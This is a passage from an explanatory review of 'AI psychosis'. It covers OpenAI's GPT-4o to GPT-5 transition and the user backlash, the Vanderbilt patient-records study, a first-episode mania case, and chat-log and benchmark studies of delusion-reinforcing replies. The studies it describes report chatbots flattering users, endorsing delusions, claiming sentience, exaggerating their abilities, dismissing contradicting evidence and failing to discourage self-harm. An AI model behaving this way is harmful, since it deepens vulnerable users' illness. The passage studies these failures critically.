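Pierre largely agreed with Jutla about responsibility. He wrote that prevention requires changes to the products as well as to users' behaviour. He said companies should make chatbots less sycophantic, train them to detect signs of mental illness, strengthen warnings and guardrails, and have them give therapeutic responses when needed. He had taken a similar position in August 2025 in PBS's *What to know about ‘AI psychosis’ and the effect of AI chatbots*, where he described "a sort of shared responsibility" and suggested warnings about what inappropriate use looks like.

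Pierre added tobacco and guns to Jutla's comparison with gambling. He said such industries have resisted safety changes that reduce profits, and have often made them only after government regulation and class action lawsuits.

This answers the complaint that Pierre put too much of the burden on users, but not the point about Ms. A. He again listed AI literacy among the remedies without explaining why it should work for others when it had not worked for her. His tobacco comparison supports Jutla's point, since many people smoke knowing that it is dangerous. Pierre could reasonably have said that literacy lowers the risk for some people without protecting everyone, but one patient's case can't show whether that is true.

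Ms. A relapsed even though she was using GPT-5, a model designed to be less validating. That would be expected if lost sleep and her medicines were major causes of the relapse. It suggests that neither a better chatbot nor a better-informed user removes the need for ordinary psychiatric care.

### The GPT-5 backlash

Pierre doubts that companies will voluntarily make their chatbots much safer. His main evidence is what happened when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. He thinks the agreeableness that puts some people at risk also gives chatbots their mass appeal. With chatbot companies struggling to make a profit and the White House opposed to regulation, he told Jutla he was not "particularly sanguine".

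OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and simultaneously removed GPT-4o from consumer accounts without advance notice. Willison (2025) reports in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the next day Altman responded to complaints on Reddit by promising to bring it back for subscribers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, all paid users had it again by 12 August. About a week before the launch, the company had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

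On 15 August OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, adding small acknowledgements such as "Good question". It said it found no increase in sycophancy in internal tests, defining sycophancy as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". That definition leaves out much of what worries Pierre, such as the chatbot telling Ms. A "You're not crazy", which is hardly flattery and may have felt sincere to her.

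However, the backlash does not clearly show that people wanted a sycophant. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes several complaints. The change had broken some people's workflows, others suspected that OpenAI was sending their questions to cheaper models, and many resented the lack of warning. But some did miss the old model personally. One Reddit user, whose post received 10,000 upvotes, credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression and said its warmth "felt... human". Someone can value that support without wanting a chatbot to endorse their false beliefs.

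Public complaints are also an unreliable guide to what users want. In April, the most vocal users complained that ChatGPT flattered them too much. Usage data support Pierre better than these complaints do. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people who tried the April version before its release were more likely to return to it daily. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

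OpenAI still kept GPT-5 as the default and trained it further to recognise distress, in an update it began releasing on 3 October. It also added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, which directly address immersion. But later that month Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and it let customers choose friendlier personalities.

OpenAI also didn't wait for a court to order changes. It released GPT-5 before the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company later in August. Outside pressure has grown since then, so it is harder to tell how much of the later work was voluntary. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general demanded that chatbot developers adopt safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in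 October 2026.

### What happened to GPT-4o

GPT-4o remained available to paying customers for another six months. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates its appeal, since people on the free plan couldn't choose it. The company said feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

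Days before OpenAI retired GPT-4o, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were making their own substitutes. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using the model inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

Developers can still use two versions of GPT-4o in their own software, but OpenAI will shut both down on 14 January 2027. They date from August and November 2024, before the updates that Altman called too sycophantic, so Ms. A probably used neither.

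## What have patient records and chat logs shown since?

Chatbot-linked psychosis was rare in patient records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records and published their results in JAMA Psychiatry on 7 October 2026. Psychiatric News reports that 215,712 people received mental health care at the centre between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers judged that 28 of them, about one in 7,700, had psychosis linked with chatbot use.

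An earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, explains how the researchers found these patients. They searched the records for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then discarded any that had nothing to do with AI or whose main diagnosis didn't include psychosis, which left 73 patients. Three raters read the notes and put 28 of them in the AI psychosis group. Another 17 had used AI in a neutral way, and the other 28 had delusions about AI, although nothing in their notes showed that they had used a chatbot. That last group could include someone who believes that an AI has bugged their flat.

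The raters also judged the chatbot's role. In 18 of the 28 cases of AI psychosis (64%), they called it an "amplifier", meaning that it made existing symptoms worse. In six (21%), it was the "object", meaning that the delusion was about the chatbot. That leaves at most four cases in which it was a "catalyst" that brought on new symptoms. This fits Pierre's guess to PBS that chatbots worsen psychosis much more often than they induce it.

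Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about the strange things they are experiencing. A chatbot will always give them answers. But first episodes often happen in young people, who may simply use chatbots more. The chatbot also may not have started the episode, since symptoms can build up for months before a diagnosis.

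### What the records can miss

The search finds a case only if a clinician asked about chatbots, or the patient mentioned one, and somebody wrote it down. Few clinicians would have thought to ask in 2023. The search also misses people who never sought help or who went to another hospital. On the other hand, some of the 28 may have used chatbots heavily because they were already ill. The raters had to judge this from notes that others had written for other purposes, using a scale that nobody has validated clinically.

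The figure of one in 7,700 is a share of everyone who received mental health care at Vanderbilt, including people with no psychosis and people who had never used a chatbot. So it doesn't measure the risk to a heavy user, or how many people with psychosis have gotten worse because of a chatbot.

Still, at least one psychiatrist, John Torous, has had a similar experience. Torous directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard teaching hospital. After reading the news stories, he expected a wave of cases in his clinic, but it never came, according to the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026).

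Twenty-four of the 28 Vanderbilt cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers point to that model's sycophancy. If the cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have come after that date, so there was a real increase. But many more people were using chatbots by then. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, note that ChatGPT reached 800 million weekly users within three years of its launch. If cases rose in proportion to users, growth alone would account for the increase provided the average number of users was about four and a half times as high after May 2024 as before, which is quite plausible.

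Press coverage probably also led more clinicians to ask about chatbots from mid-2025. The search term "ChatGPT" matched in only 15 of the 28 cases, so it isn't clear how many of these patients were using GPT-4o. To isolate the effect of sycophancy, researchers would need to compare similar people who used different models for similar lengths of time.

### A patient with no history of mental illness

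In *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, Klaus Munkholm and Østergaard (2026) describe a man in his twenties who started using ChatGPT intensely while writing his master's thesis. He gradually moved on to personal matters, at first asking for advice on self-development. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market, which would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians about them.

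He went into hospital voluntarily, though the staff then gave him sedatives against his will. His symptoms gradually cleared up after he left. Seven months later he was well and working full time.

This case has fewer other possible explanations than Ms. A's. Neither the man nor his family had any history of mental illness, he had not taken drugs, and a physical examination found nothing wrong. If the chatbot caused his illness, his case fits Pierre's definition of AI-induced psychosis.

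One case like this can show that severe delusions sometimes develop during intense chatbot use in a person with no known psychiatric history, but not that he would have stayed well without ChatGPT. Bipolar disorder often begins in early adulthood, sometimes in people with no family history, so he might have had a first episode anyway. Mania also makes people talk more and sleep less, so by the later weeks his heavy use may have been partly a symptom. Seven good months are encouraging, but people with bipolar disorder can stay well for longer than that between episodes.

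### Nineteen people's chat logs

Patient records rarely contain the conversations themselves. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected them from people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them. Some answered a survey advertised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people emotionally harmed by AI. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, leaving 19 users and 391,562 messages. Two users account for almost half of the messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was GPT-4o for 81% of messages and GPT-5 for about 12%.

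Nine users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. One believed that a mistaken piece of physics let them see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Another saw the chatbot as omniscient and sacred, which is very close to what Pierre calls deification. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person, and many apparently felt they had a conscious friend or lover rather than a god.

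The researchers had too many messages to label by hand, so they used a language model to check each one for 28 features. They counted a message as endorsing a delusion if it seemed to express sincere belief in something impossible or extremely implausible. On average across users, 29.4% of the chatbot's messages met this definition, compared with 15.5% of the user's own. These figures are approximate, since people who checked 20 of the labels for chatbot endorsement disagreed with five.

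More than 70% of the chatbots' messages met the study's definition of sycophancy. But that definition includes summarising what the user has just said, which a good therapist also does. More worryingly, 37.5% of messages attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, and one chatbot compared a user to Einstein.

Moore and colleagues also found that when either party expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also continued for longer after messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient or exaggerated its abilities, and after messages that gave the user grand significance. The researchers do not single out a similar link for endorsing delusions in general.

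The result mostly shows that declarations of love turn up in long conversations. The analysis compares messages at the same relative point in a conversation, such as halfway through, and a message at that point has more messages after it only if the whole conversation is longer. The researchers accept that romance could prolong conversations or could take time to develop.

The study also has no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so it can't show how unusual its findings are. Jared Moore's own summary was cautious. He told Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots seem to encourage these spirals, "or at least play a role in" them.

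### Who influences whom?

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same 19 people's logs to ask what makes the next message more likely to be delusional. Their statistical model has four kinds of influence: the chatbot on the user, the user on the chatbot, and each of them on their own later messages. For the user's next message, it works roughly like this:

log-odds of a delusional message = the user's baseline + influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages + influence of the user's own earlier delusional messages

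A matching equation describes the chatbot. Each delusional message adds to the relevant influence, which then fades at a rate the researchers estimated from the logs. If new delusional messages arrive before the old influence has faded, the effects build up.

| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Average influence (log-odds) | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
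| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 | 3.0 |

A delusional message from the user very strongly affects the chatbot's next reply, but the effect mostly fades within a couple of turns. The chatbot's own delusional messages affect its later ones for longer, and they are almost twice as frequent as the user's, so their effects build up more. Averaged over the conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself was by far the strongest of the four influences.

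Self-consistency complicates an account like Pierre's, which centres on agreement. A chatbot that only agreed with its user would express doubts as soon as the user did. But a language model continues the text in front of it, including its own earlier replies, so it may carry on with the delusion even after the user begins to doubt it. When one of Moore's participants showed the chatbot articles and friends' accounts that contradicted its claims about AI sentience, the chatbot dismissed them. The simulations by Chandra's team leave out this effect, since their sycophantic bot responds only to the user's latest opinion.

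I would not go as far as dropping sycophancy from the explanation, though, and neither do Mehta and colleagues.

 

The strongest influence in the table is on the chatbot's messages, but it is the patient who falls ill, so influences on the user's messages matter too. The chatbot influenced those messages about as much as the user did, and removing its influence from the model made the fit to the conversations significantly worse. The problem may also start with agreement, if the chatbot first endorses an idea to please the user and then keeps endorsing it.

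The study can't prove that any of these influences is causal. It shows that one kind of message helps predict another, but a third factor could explain both. For example, if a conversation stays on faster-than-light travel for an hour, a run of delusional replies may reflect the topic as much as the chatbot's consistency. The language model that labelled each message was also given the three before it, which could make neighbouring labels too similar. An experiment would show whether the influences are causal, but trying to make people delusional would be unethical.

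Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, argue that explanations based on sycophancy focus too narrowly on beliefs. They think a chatbot's constant affirmation may change a person's whole sense of what is real, so they still feel part of a shared world while retreating into a private one.

Pierre's group at UCSF and researchers at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records, which neither the Vanderbilt study nor the Stanford-led work on chat logs could do properly. López González reports that Sarma hopes to find markers of an approaching crisis, which companies could use to restrict access or alert a child's parents. In January, UCSF (2026) said the study was due to launch later in the year. No results appear to be out yet.

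### How newer models respond

Kirgis and colleagues compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the ChatGPT app. Another language model played a user with conspiracy theories, signs of psychosis or mania, or pseudoscientific ideas, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each had 14 conversations of 20 turns. The research assistants graded every reply for harmful behaviour, such as sycophancy or reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

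GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for harmful behaviour. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, and GPT-5 more as the conversation went on and the need grew. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply and was more often sycophantic than critical. In one conversation, the simulated user agreed to ring a crisis line, then kept chatting from the ambulance and the hospital, and GPT-5 went along with it.

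This was a small test with no real patients, and 20 turns is short compared with the sessions that worry Pierre. The results may also become outdated quickly. In October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through its developer interface and found far more helpful behaviour than harmful behaviour. A test of the same product two months earlier had shown the reverse.

Jutla, who had criticised Pierre's advice on AI literacy, was the corresponding author of another study, in which clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies to psychotic prompts. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three versions tested often replied inappropriately or only partly appropriately. GPT-5 did better than the free version, which most people use. People at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor, and so less able to pay for a better version.

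The best evidence on more recent models comes from Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*. They gave newer models 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions, and asked each model to write the next reply. Another language model then checked the replies for "delusional" behaviour, which included endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient, exaggerating the model's abilities and talking mystically about awakening.

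GPT-5.4 behaved in these ways in 15.6% of its replies, compared with about 50% for GPT-4o. That is a big improvement, especially as the conversations already contained many delusional replies from the original chatbot. It suggests that a model can recover after such replies, so the self-consistency in the older logs isn't inevitable. But newer models are not always better. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, behaved in these ways in about 32% of its replies, compared with 64% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20.

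These rates would be overestimates for ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose harmful conversations. But they may be underestimates for real chatbot products. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same conversations, it did much better than the original chatbots had, perhaps because the test left out product features such as memory of earlier chats.

The models behaved worse in longer conversations. Adding 100 earlier messages raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for what the chatbot had already said. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This is better evidence of a dose effect than Pierre's observations in hospital, because the researchers varied the conversation length themselves. But they measured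 only the chatbot's replies, not the effect on the person reading them. They also tested models only as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and companies have since released newer ones.
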